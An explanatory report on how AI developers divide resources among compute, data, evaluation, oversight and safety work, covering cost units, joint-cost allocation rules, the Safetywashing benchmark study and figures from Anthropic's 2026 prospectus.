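# How AI developers divide their resources among compute, data, oversight and evaluation, and how the division is measured

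## The kinds of cost and the units they are counted in

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A few companies build the leading systems, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the specialised chips, data and skilled staff needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

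A developer has to divide its resources because a chip training the next model cannot run a model for customers in the same hour, and money spent on data cannot also pay for safety tests. Companies publish little about how they divide them, so outsiders work it out from financial accounts, technical papers and estimates. Every resulting figure depends on how the people who compiled it categorized the costs and which unit they used.

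Several groups want such figures. Managers need them to decide where the next batch of chips should go. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that decision as dividing the same chips among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer. Investors want to know whether a company loses money on each customer it serves, in which case growth increases the losses, or on research, which management could in principle cut. A regulator that reserved a minimum share of computing for safety would have to check compliance, which is hard. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or runs a finished one, but that it is more difficult to tell safety research from capability research. Researchers use the figures to study competition. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*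 (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer could copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

### From raw data to a running product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that in practice they overlap and repeat. It has no separate stage for experiments or evaluation, but both cost money, so an account of spending has to add them.

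Developers and data workers first collect raw data, clean it, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put it into a form that a model can learn from. Labour is a large part of the cost of this stage, which also includes any licence fees and the computing that automatic filters use. Filtering can also be a safety measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of training data greatly affects what a model can do and tends to do.

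The next kind of cost is experiments. Before a company commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial ("synthetic") data and train models that the public never sees. The costs are chips and research salaries.

The final training run produces the model that the company releases. It begins with pre-training, usually the largest part, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chips account for most of its cost.

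Post-training, the later stage of training, adapts the model to its intended use. Engineers train it further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. People judge the outputs, or an automatic check does, such as testing whether a piece of code runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this stage's computing needs as moderate and its labour needs as high, though synthetic data is reducing the labour.

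Whether the "final training run" includes post-training depends on the definition. Denain and Wu include it, and they count a base model only once when a company releases both the base and a refined version. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their article, leaves out the preparatory trials that the industry calls "derisking runs". Under these definitions, a figure for the final run covers much less than the cost of developing the model.

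Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results satisfy them. Evaluation requires compute to run the tests and people, some of them expensive specialists, to write the tests and judge difficult answers.

On release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests, and starts paying for the computing that customers use. A company may also release a system only to its own staff, which uses chips but brings in no revenue. For as long as the system runs, staff and software monitor what it does, collect complaints and correct faults. Some corrections require further training, which adds new data and chip costs.

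### What each category holds

Here, "compute" means computing capacity used on AI chips, whatever the unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for the chips together with the software and infrastructure that run them, and notes that others use it for the number of calculations or for the hardware alone. Compute has three main uses. Research compute goes to experiments, data generation and training. Serving compute runs finished models for customers. Internal usage is the compute used when a company's own staff and automated agents run its models for company work.

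In company accounts, compute costs include more than chips. Daily Sabah, in *Anthropic's IPO*, lists fees to cloud providers, data-centre facilities and rent, equipment leases and energy among Anthropic's costs. Accounting lines also don't match the three uses neatly. Tom's Hardware (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's "cost of revenue" is the cost of running Claude for paying customers, while its research and development line combines training, research and internal use. Treating that whole line as research therefore overstates research spending.

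Estimates of staff cost depend a good deal on whether they include share awards. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the salaries and share awards of the researchers, engineers and managers on a project, and excludes operations staff and data-centre employees. Its median estimate is 330,000 dollars per person per year, with a 90 percent interval from 210,000 to 690,000, and most of that spread comes from share awards. For four models released between 2020 and 2023, research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost with share awards and 19 to 33 percent without them.

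Data costs cover training material that developers license, collect, generate or have people label. Evaluation means testing a model's abilities, reliability or dangers, before or after release. Oversight means checking what a system does in use, through human review or automated monitoring, with the power to intervene.

The borders between these three need a convention, because the same person may do all three jobs at the same wage. Suppose a contractor compares two answers so that the model can learn from her preference. That is labelling for training, and it counts as data cost. If she grades answers in a test before release, her pay is an evaluation cost. If she reads the log of an automated agent's actions and can stop the agent, it is oversight. (Should the company later train on her stop decisions, the work has served two purposes and somebody must decide how to split it.)

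Published breakdowns seldom go into this much detail. Epoch AI divides company spending into research compute, other compute, staffing and a remainder, and for Anthropic it could not separate staffing. The costs of data, evaluation and oversight are spread across these four categories and not reported separately.

### Money, chip-hours, operations and staff time

Costs are commonly counted in four units. Money can be used for every kind of cost, at the prices of a given time and place. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, whether busy or idle. Arithmetic operations are the calculations chips perform for a model. Staff time, in hours or full-time years, measures only people's effort.

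Denain and Wu convert operations into money in two steps:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the job achieves. They assume the Nvidia H800, which has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. They put utilisation at 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and the price at 1.50 to 3.00 dollars per chip-hour.

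A run of 10^25 operations, an invented but realistic size, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation and costs about 22 million dollars at 2 dollars per chip-hour. The same number of operations would cost 12 million dollars at the most favourable utilisation and price in those ranges, and 56 million at the least favourable.

Utilisation also differs between activities. A model learning from rewards must first generate many answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. At 10 percent, the same 10^25 operations would cost about 56 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour, two and a half times as much as in pre-training. Failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs also lower utilisation in experiments. The final run therefore makes up a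 larger share of the total, and experiments a smaller share, when the work is counted in operations rather than money.

Price assumptions can cause even larger errors. When Anthropic raised 3.5 billion dollars in March 2025, Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* converted the sum into 285 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, using a public list price of 12.29 dollars an hour. At the prices that Denain and Wu assume for the similar H800, the same sum would buy between 1.2 and 2.3 billion hours. Large customers do not pay list prices, so a conversion that uses them is a poor estimate of how much computing a developer can run.

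Human review shows most clearly how a category's rank can change with the unit. An employee who costs 330,000 dollars a year and works 2,000 hours costs 165 dollars an hour, as much as 55 to 110 chip-hours at 3.00 to 1.50 dollars each. Suppose a company employs ten such people to review what its agents do, and also runs an automated monitor that uses half a million chip-hours a year at 2 dollars each. The reviewers cost 3.3 million dollars and the monitor costs 1 million. Measured in chip-hours, however, the monitor accounts for almost all of the total, because the reviewers use little more than their own laptops. Many reviewers earn far less than an AI engineer, but even at 30 dollars an hour, an hour of review costs as much as 10 to 20 chip-hours, and a compute report will still omit it.

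### What a company has spent and what it has promised to spend

A company's spending in a period is the cost of what it used in that period. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy capacity later, often over many years. The two amounts can differ by a factor of a hundred, but headline writers often use them interchangeably.

In one example, drawn from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and, by the outlet's own calculation, had committed to roughly $800 billion in further capacity. Other reports give different totals. A Reuters report of 29 September, published by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gave at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* later gave $900.9 billion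 in purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due through 2030, plus $150 to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed dollar amounts.

These totals come from different documents, use different definitions, and combine commitments that are binding to very different degrees. About 80 percent of the 518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, and if Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than agreed, it "must pay Google the difference", according to CNA. Its agreements with xAI, worth up to 84.5 billion, are largely cancelable at 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), objects that MarketWatch's estimate of 807 billion also combines firm commitments with potential spending and so does not measure fixed liabilities.

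Once a company has committed to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, moving some chips from serving customers to safety research adds almost nothing to the bill, but the company loses the service or research that those chips would otherwise have delivered.

A developer that buys chips pays for them up front, but can keep using them after any single training run, so only part of the price should be counted toward that run. Accountants call the part assigned to each period of use the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, was $40 million. The acquisition cost indicates how much capital a would-be competitor has to raise, and the amortised cost is the relevant figure for the economics of the model.

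Their method starts from the observation that chips lose value mainly because better ones appear. They assume that the hardware keeps about 72 percent of its value after each year. First they write the purchase price down to its value on the day training starts. Then they charge the run for the value lost while it lasts:

amortised cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that corresponds to 72 percent. A three-month run therefore uses up about 8 percent of the hardware's starting value. For a chip initially worth 25,000 dollars, including its share of servers and networking, the charge is about 92 cents an hour. Energy is an additional cost, calculated from the chip's rated power, the average fraction of that power it draws, the data centre's overhead for cooling and distribution, and the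 price of electricity.

A simpler method is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud provider's rental price. Cottier and colleagues also tried this and got costs about twice as high on average, which they regard as an overestimate because most developers own their chips or rent them on private terms. Two cost estimates for one training run can therefore differ by a factor of two even when both use the same figure for the run's size.

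### The same safety budget as 6, 4 or 3 percent

Suppose a team spends 100 million dollars in a year: 75 million on compute and 25 million on staff, data and everything else. Research accounts for 50 million of the compute spending, including 3 million for safety research. That 3 million is 6 percent of research compute, 4 percent of all compute and 3 percent of total spending. All three percentages are accurate measures of the team's "safety share", and a company that wants to look generous will quote the highest.

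The result also depends on the unit and on what counts as safety work. If the chips doing safety research run at half the utilisation of the other research chips, the 6 percent becomes about 3 percent when measured in arithmetic operations. If 2 million of the staff budget pays people to review the system's actions, and the team counts that as safety work, safety's share of spending rises from 3 to 5 percent, but its shares of compute don't change. Dividing the 3 million by a ten-year, billion-dollar contract for future capacity gives 0.3 percent, but this compares one year of spending with ten years of commitments.

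Public targets also use different units. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to align superintelligence, which means making AI far more capable than people act as intended. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For the invented team, 20 percent of a year's compute would be 15 million dollars. A third of its research budget, with 50 million in compute and 16 million in salaries, would be 22 million, and the team could spend some of that on people or on ethics work that the OpenAI pledge did not cover.

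## Costs that serve several purposes at once

A company's safety share also depends on how it counts work that serves both safety and another purpose. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers may make it both more useful and less dangerous, with one bill for both results. Dam builders also had to divide shared costs, since a single reservoir can control floods, supply water and generate power. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, a survey of methods for dividing such costs, traces some of the methods to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency, in the 1930s.

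Accountants call a cost direct when they can trace it to one purpose, as with the salary of someone who only writes tests for knowledge of biological weapons. An indirect cost, such as office rent, supports many activities. A shared cost pays for a single piece of work that serves two or more purposes. Better records can turn some indirect costs into direct ones, for instance when a company meters electricity by team. They can't do this for a shared cost, because when a training example serves two purposes, the chip processes it once for both. The company therefore needs an allocation rule to divide the cost among the purposes.

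Shared costs are not always obvious. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, describe towns considering a joint water supply. Some towns must first pump the water up to a reservoir, and the pumps they need depend on the pressure in the regional network. The cost of distributing water within those towns is therefore partly tied to the joint project, even though each town needs its own pipes whether or not it joins. The cost of an AI company's safety tests is similarly hard to separate if it depends on software that the product team has already built.

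### One project and four ways to split its cost

Suppose a company spends 100, in any currency, on training a model with feedback from raters. It wants the model to answer hard questions better, which is a capability purpose, and to make fewer false or harmful statements, which is a safety purpose. A project for capability alone would cost 80, and one for safety alone would cost 60. Combining them saves 40 because the same raters, software and training runs serve both purposes.

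| Rule | Calculation for safety | Safety pays | Capability pays | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 100 − 80 | 20 | 80 | How much would the company save by dropping the safety purpose? |
| Safety counted first | 60 | 60 | 40 | What would the project cost if safety were the only reason for it? |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 100 × 60 ÷ (60 + 80) | about 43 | about 57 | What does each purpose pay if both get the same percentage discount on going alone? |
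| Shapley value | (20 + 60) ÷ 2 | 40 | 60 | What does each purpose pay if neither has a claim to come first? |

The 20 and the 60 are also the lowest and highest amounts that can be assigned to safety under two principles of fairness set out by Young and colleagues. No participant should pay more than it would alone, and none should pay less than the extra cost of including it. If only 15 were assigned to safety, 85 would be assigned to capability, which is more than the 80 capability would cost alone, so capability would be subsidising safety. Every figure from 20 to 60 satisfies both principles, so a company can defend figures that differ by a factor of three.

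Rules that ignore these alternatives can give figures outside the range. For example, if the company splits the bill in proportion to the number of rated examples, and one example in ten concerns safety, it assigns 10 to safety, which is half of the 20 that safety added to the cost.

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, reprinted in *A value for n-person games* (2009), on what it is worth to a player to take part in a game. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls proposing in 1962 that firms could read Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to assign costs internally. To apply the method, imagine the purposes joining the project one at a time, each paying whatever it adds to the cost when it joins. The Shapley value is the average payment over all possible orders:

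payment by purpose i = sum of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [c(S) − c(S without i)]

The sum covers every group of purposes S that includes i, where s is the number of purposes in S, n is the number in the whole project, and c is the cost of serving a group. With two purposes, both weights are one half, so safety's share of the cost is ½ × 60 + ½ × (100 − 80) = 40.

### Why no rule is uniquely correct

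Shapley showed that three axioms are enough to determine his value uniquely. Applied to costs, they require that:

- the payments add up to the total, and a purpose that adds no cost pays nothing;
- two purposes that affect costs in the same way pay the same;
- the payments for two separate projects add up to the payment for both taken together.

The result is unique only under those axioms. A manager who thinks the company exists to sell a capable product, and that safety is an addition to it, has no reason to average over an order in which safety came first. She would charge safety 20, and she would not be making a mathematical error.

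Allocation rules disagree more as the number of participants grows. The separable costs-remaining benefits method, another common rule, charges each participant its incremental cost and divides the rest in proportion to what each would still save compared with going alone. In the invented project this gives 40 and 60, the same as the Shapley value, but the two methods usually differ when there are three or more participants.

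Young and colleagues compared seven methods of dividing the cost of a real water system, which six groups of Swedish municipalities shared for 83.82 million kronor. The group around Malmö could have supplied itself for 20.81 million. It would have paid 34.22 million if the groups had divided the cost by population, 28.48 million if they had divided it by demand for water, and between 16.66 and 18.82 million under the other five methods.

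All the methods had faults. Under the Shapley value, three neighbouring groups paid 430,000 kronor more in total than it would have cost them to build a system together. When the researchers added a 4 million kronor overrun to the total cost, one group paid less than before under the separable-costs method. They concluded that no single method is best, though they thought the separable-costs method might be one of the worst.

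One argument for the upper limit on payments is that participants need a reason to cooperate, since towns can refuse to join a scheme that overcharges them. That argument is weaker for a safety purpose inside a company, where participation isn't voluntary. Young and colleagues point out, however, that requiring each participant to pay at least its incremental cost makes sense on grounds of fairness even where cooperation is compulsory. When the payments must cover the whole bill, this lower limit is mathematically equivalent to the upper one.

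Estimating the inputs is a bigger practical problem than choosing the rule. The 80 and the 60 are the estimated costs of projects that nobody ran, and the people who estimate them may have a stake in the result. If the capability-only estimate rises from 80 to 90, safety's incremental cost halves to 10 and its Shapley value falls to 35. The number of estimates also grows quickly, because every combination of participants or purposes needs its own. The Swedish region's 18 municipalities could form 262,143 groups, so the researchers combined them into six units. An AI project with ten purposes would need 1,023 estimates.

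Young and colleagues cite Ransmeier (1942) and Thomas (1974), who concluded that no allocation of joint costs has an economic justification. A company can make many decisions without allocating joint costs. To decide whether to keep the safety purpose, it can compare that purpose's benefit with the 20 it would save by dropping it. To decide on the whole project, it can compare all the benefits with the full cost of 100. It needs to divide the 100 only when it charges departments or publishes a safety share.

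### Shared costs in AI development

In feedback training, raters often judge usefulness and harmlessness in the same comparison, so most of the cost is shared. Costs are easier to split in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Software for examining the model's internal calculations is a shared cost if safety researchers use it to look for deception and product engineers use it to find out why the model fails at arithmetic. The hours each team spends on its own question are direct costs.

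Security spending has a different pattern, because measures that meet the more demanding purpose also meet the less demanding one. Suppose a company would spend 30 for commercial reasons, to stop competitors and ordinary criminals from stealing its model, and 50 for safety, to stop a foreign intelligence service. The 50 also covers the commercial need. Safety therefore adds only 20 to the company's spending, but a company with the same safety aim and no commercial secrets would have to spend all 50. The Shapley value for safety is the average of these two figures, 35.

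When a test has two uses, its entire cost can be shared between them. For example, a company may test whether its model can break into computer systems, then use the results to judge the danger and to improve a product that finds software faults. Suppose the test costs 100 and either use alone would require all of it. Once the test is funded for one use, the other adds no cost, so safety's share can be anything from 0 to 100. The Shapley value is 50, the average of what safety adds to the cost when it is counted first (100) and second (0).

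Robustness testing checks whether a model still works properly on difficult or hostile inputs, and its cost needs to be split by type of input. Testing whether a model copes with spelling mistakes is mainly product work. There is a stronger case for counting tests against "jailbreaks", inputs written to get a model past its restrictions, as safety work, although business customers also want models that resist them.

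The share of compute attributed to safety can depend on how a company accounts for idle chips, even if the work stays the same. Suppose a company, like Anthropic, runs several kinds of work on a shared pool of compute. It reserves 1,000 chips: 700 for customers at the busiest hour, 250 for capability research and 50 for safety research. Customers use only 400 on average, which leaves 300 idle. If the company charges the idle chips to serving customers, because it reserved them for that purpose, safety accounts for 50 of 1,000 chips, or 5 percent. If it spreads their cost over all the chips in use, safety accounts for 50 of 700, or about 7 percent. An audit would need a written rule for assigning the cost of idle chips.

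### Safety tests that track general ability

Classifying work by whether it made the model safer requires tests that can measure safety, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many of the available tests are poorly suited to this. They studied benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, and asked whether those promoted as safety tests measure anything apart from general ability.

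The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. The team adjusted the safety tests so that a higher score always meant safer, then compared the models' ranking on each test with their ranking by capabilities score. The measure they used was Spearman's correlation, which is 100 percent when two rankings are identical and −100 percent when one reverses the other.

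| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
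| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so the four tests at the top of the table rank models much as another capability test would. Overall, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and training compute. A developer could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", which they say can be intentional or not. They attribute it to public relations, to researchers who want safety grants, and to a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

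A test's scoring formula can matter as much as its subject. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on the same questions. The Brier score, which combines calibration with accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1 percent.

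These correlations compare finished models, so they are weak evidence of what any one project achieved, and the 78.7 percent figure does not measure the share of a cost that went to capabilities. A safety property that usually improves with scale may still need expensive work. The result for weapons knowledge is also almost inevitable, since the test counts correct answers as unsafe and more capable models know more.

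The study is now dated, since it covers only models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Its findings suggest that the correlations change over time. Two older robustness tests may once have measured something distinct from general performance, but by 2024 their results mostly followed it. The study recommends that new safety tests report their correlation with capability and that developers recheck existing tests as training methods change. Gan's warning suggests that safety research was still hard to tell from capability research in 2026.

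### Official definitions of research spending

Official statistics and company accounts don't separate the two either. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the international guide for surveys of research spending. Its second chapter, *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), defines research and development as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. The work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

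These criteria exclude some safety spending from R&D. In the OECD's medical example, routine blood tests are not research, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. By the same reasoning, inventing a method to detect deception in a model counts as research, but everyday monitoring and running an established set of tests before each release do not. If a routine trial exposes a fault that requires new experimental work, the OECD counts that work as "feedback R&D".

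The OECD manual recommends dividing research by type (basic research, applied research and experimental development) according to the expected use of the results. It also lists scientific fields, defined mainly by content, and most technical work on both AI safety and AI capability would fall under computer and information sciences. The OECD does not recommend dividing business research by social objective, because companies are unlikely to think of their spending in those terms. But it accepts that a country with a specific policy, on health or defence for example, may want to collect such figures, and a government could justify collecting them for AI safety in the same way.

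Some national surveys avoid the allocation problem by letting companies report the same spending under two overlapping technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. This way, the invented project would count as 100 for safety and 100 for capability. Nobody has to choose a rule for dividing the spending, but the categories add up to more than the total, and shares calculated from them can mislead.

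In the United States, the accounting standard ASC 730 requires companies to disclose their research and development costs if the amount is material, according to a draft guide by the IRS, the federal tax authority. These costs include wages, supplies, contract research and a "reasonable" allocation of indirect costs. The international standard, IAS 38, separates research, which companies must treat as an expense, from development, which they must record as an asset once it meets certain conditions. The distinction depends on how far a project has advanced and whether it is likely to bring economic benefits. Neither standard requires companies to separate safety costs from capability costs, or to mention safety at all.

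### Intention, effect, or what would have happened anyway

There is no official category for safety spending, so people who want to calculate its share of the total have three main ways to classify work: by what the company intended, by what the work achieved, or by how much of it the company would have done anyway. The feedback-training project that cost 100 gives a different result under each.

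Classifying by intention means labeling a project by the purpose stated in its budget request. If the safety team proposed the project and wrote that its main aim was to reduce false and harmful statements, all 100 counts as safety, but none of it does if the product team proposed the same work to improve the answers. The company knows the label when the work starts, and failed safety research still counts, as failed projects do in the OECD's definition of research. However, a company that wants a higher safety share can easily get one by routing shared projects through its safety team.

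Ren and colleagues favour judging work by its effects, and want developers to claim improved safety only when it has improved by more than general ability would explain. Suppose the project cuts the model's rate of false statements from 40 to 20 percent, while equally able models without such training average 26 percent. General ability then accounts for 14 points of the 20-point drop, and the other 6 are an additional safety gain. Dividing the project's cost in the same proportion would count 30 percent of it as safety spending. But this division is another allocation rule, and the result depends on finding a fair set of comparison models. The method would also count none of the cost as safety spending if the project achieved nothing, however serious the attempt.

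The third approach, the incremental rule, counts only what the company would not have spent if not for safety, which gives 20. Ren and colleagues similarly write that safety research should improve safety "beyond the standard development trajectory". The rule suits a public pledge, since people who hear a company promise resources for safety presumably want to know what it is adding.

The weakness of this method is that the baseline, meaning what the company would have done anyway, can change. If customers stop buying models that make false statements, the company will do the whole project for commercial reasons, and the safety cost will fall from 20 to 0 even though the same people are doing the same work. The company also has to estimate the baseline, and outsiders can't check that estimate because it describes something that didn't happen.

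Published safety shares are probably based on intention, because it is the easiest of the three to record. When a company counts all of a shared project as safety work, it reports more than the amount it added for safety.

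## Company accounts and outside estimates of spending

Calculating the share of spending that goes to safety also requires a figure for total spending, which outsiders had to estimate for the leading developers until recently. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training individual models by adding up hardware and staff costs. Better evidence became available on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

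The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) lists the blanks in the first version of the company's prospectus, including the third-quarter results and the whole table of contractual obligations. Anthropic filled in most of them in an amendment on 2 November. It had a deadline because US rules would generally have treated its June accounts as out of date from 13 November. A company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than leaks. But the company decides how to group its costs, and Anthropic's groups don't match the categories of safety, evaluation and oversight.

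### How much of Anthropic's compute serves customers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its cost of revenue, the line for running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware used these figures to set limits on how the compute was divided:

serving paying customers ≤ 2.38 ÷ 8.95 = 27 percent of compute

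training, research and internal use ≥ 8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64 = $5.93 billion, or 66 percent

The first figure is a maximum because cost of revenue might include items other than compute. The 0.64 in the second line is the outlet's estimate of the most Anthropic could have spent serving free users of Claude. Subtracting both maximums leaves the minimum spent on everything other than serving users.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
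|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. After that cost, the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Its losses therefore came from other spending. The compute bill rose by $6.6 billion, and if the limits are close to the true figures, about 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use.

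Anthropic partly chose that division. It stated in the prospectus that customers wanted more compute than it had. It runs its chips as one pool and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), assigns them wherever they are most productive. So it kept about two-thirds of its compute for its own work while some customer demand went unmet. With more chips, it might have served more people, and the share of compute used for serving them could have been higher.

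Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell which allocation rule produced the $2.38 billion, or how much of the $5.93 billion went to experiments, final training runs or the staff's own use of Claude.

### Third-quarter compute and staff costs

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. This was 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows* (Dina, 2026). About half of the spending, $5.0 billion, went to capacity on short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

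Spending can therefore rise faster than chip capacity. Spending rose by roughly 77 percent from the second quarter, when the bill was about $5.6 billion. Anthropic did not publish the premium for short-term capacity in dollars per chip-hour, so this example assumes that short-term capacity costs 50 percent more than long-term capacity and that Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter. The $5.0 billion spent on short-term capacity would then have bought what $3.3 billion buys under a long contract, and total capacity would have risen by about 48 percent.

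Personnel cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) attributes about $1.1 billion of this to stock-based pay (shares and share options granted to employees). Cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes made up the remaining $0.6 billion. Compute cost nearly 6 times as much as personnel, or about 16 times as much if stock-based pay is excluded.

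The personnel figure was down from $1.857 billion in the second quarter. Dina explains that some option awards had fully vested, meaning employees had met the conditions for receiving them and the company had finished recording their cost. The fall therefore doesn't show that staff worked fewer hours. Headcount, which was about 5,300 at the end of September, is a better measure for comparing human effort with compute.

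Compute accounted for $18.8 billion, or 55 percent, of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses over the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from CNN Chile. TechRadar puts personnel at $4.8 billion, or another 14 percent. The remaining $10.9 billion includes marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations.

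Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating result, which leaves out stock pay and some other items. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion for the third quarter and an unadjusted loss of $567 million. The difference of about $3 billion is close to the sum of stock pay and the donation charge. Leaked figures often use adjusted measures, so spending estimates based on them may miss costs of this size.

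Anthropic's net loss is even less useful for this purpose because most of it was not spending. The loss reached $104 billion over nine months, mainly because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as the company's valuation rose.

### Internal usage at customer prices

In the amended filing, Anthropic values its employees' and automated agents' use of Claude for company work at the prices it charges customers. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that this value first passed monthly personnel expense, excluding stock pay, in April 2026. The monthly value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. At third-quarter pay levels, including stock pay would nearly triple the personnel expense used in the comparison.

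The list price of this usage overstates its cost, because customers' payments cover the chips and leave a large margin. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, so if internal usage costs about as much to run as customer usage, its cost was at most about 15 percent of its list value. The measure also changes with list prices. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. If a team switched models and did the same work, the list value of its usage would fall by about 40 percent.

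List price is a better guide to the revenue Anthropic gives up when it internally uses capacity that customers would have bought. Even then, the lost revenue is lower than the list value when large customers get discounts or resellers take a cut.

Internal usage's share of Anthropic's compute bill remains very uncertain. The company's personnel costs, excluding stock pay, were about $200 million a month in the third quarter. If personnel costs in April were similar, internal usage that month was worth a little over $200 million at list price and cost roughly $30 million to run, which is less than 2 percent of a monthly compute bill of about $1.9 billion.

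Internal usage in September is harder to estimate because it depends on when the growth occurred. Usage grew 250-fold in eight months, an average of about one doubling a month. If it grew steadily at that rate, September's usage was worth about $6.4 billion at list price and cost nearly $1 billion, or 29 percent of that month's compute. If most of the growth came before April, the share was far smaller. The disclosure is therefore consistent with internal usage being either a minor item or one of the largest in the third-quarter equivalent of the $5.93 billion line.

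### No separate line for data, evaluation, oversight or safety

Rai writes that Anthropic's staff and agents use Claude for coding and code review, for research experiments, for producing and preparing training data, and for automated evaluations and safety audits. Internal usage therefore includes part of the cost of data, evaluation and oversight, but Anthropic gives a single measure for all internal usage.

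The main cost lines are no more specific. Tom's Hardware describes three of them: cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. Each includes compute spending. Coverage of the filings by Tom's Hardware, Rai and Financial Express (*Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026) gives no separate figure for data, evaluation, oversight or safety, and US accounting rules don't require one.

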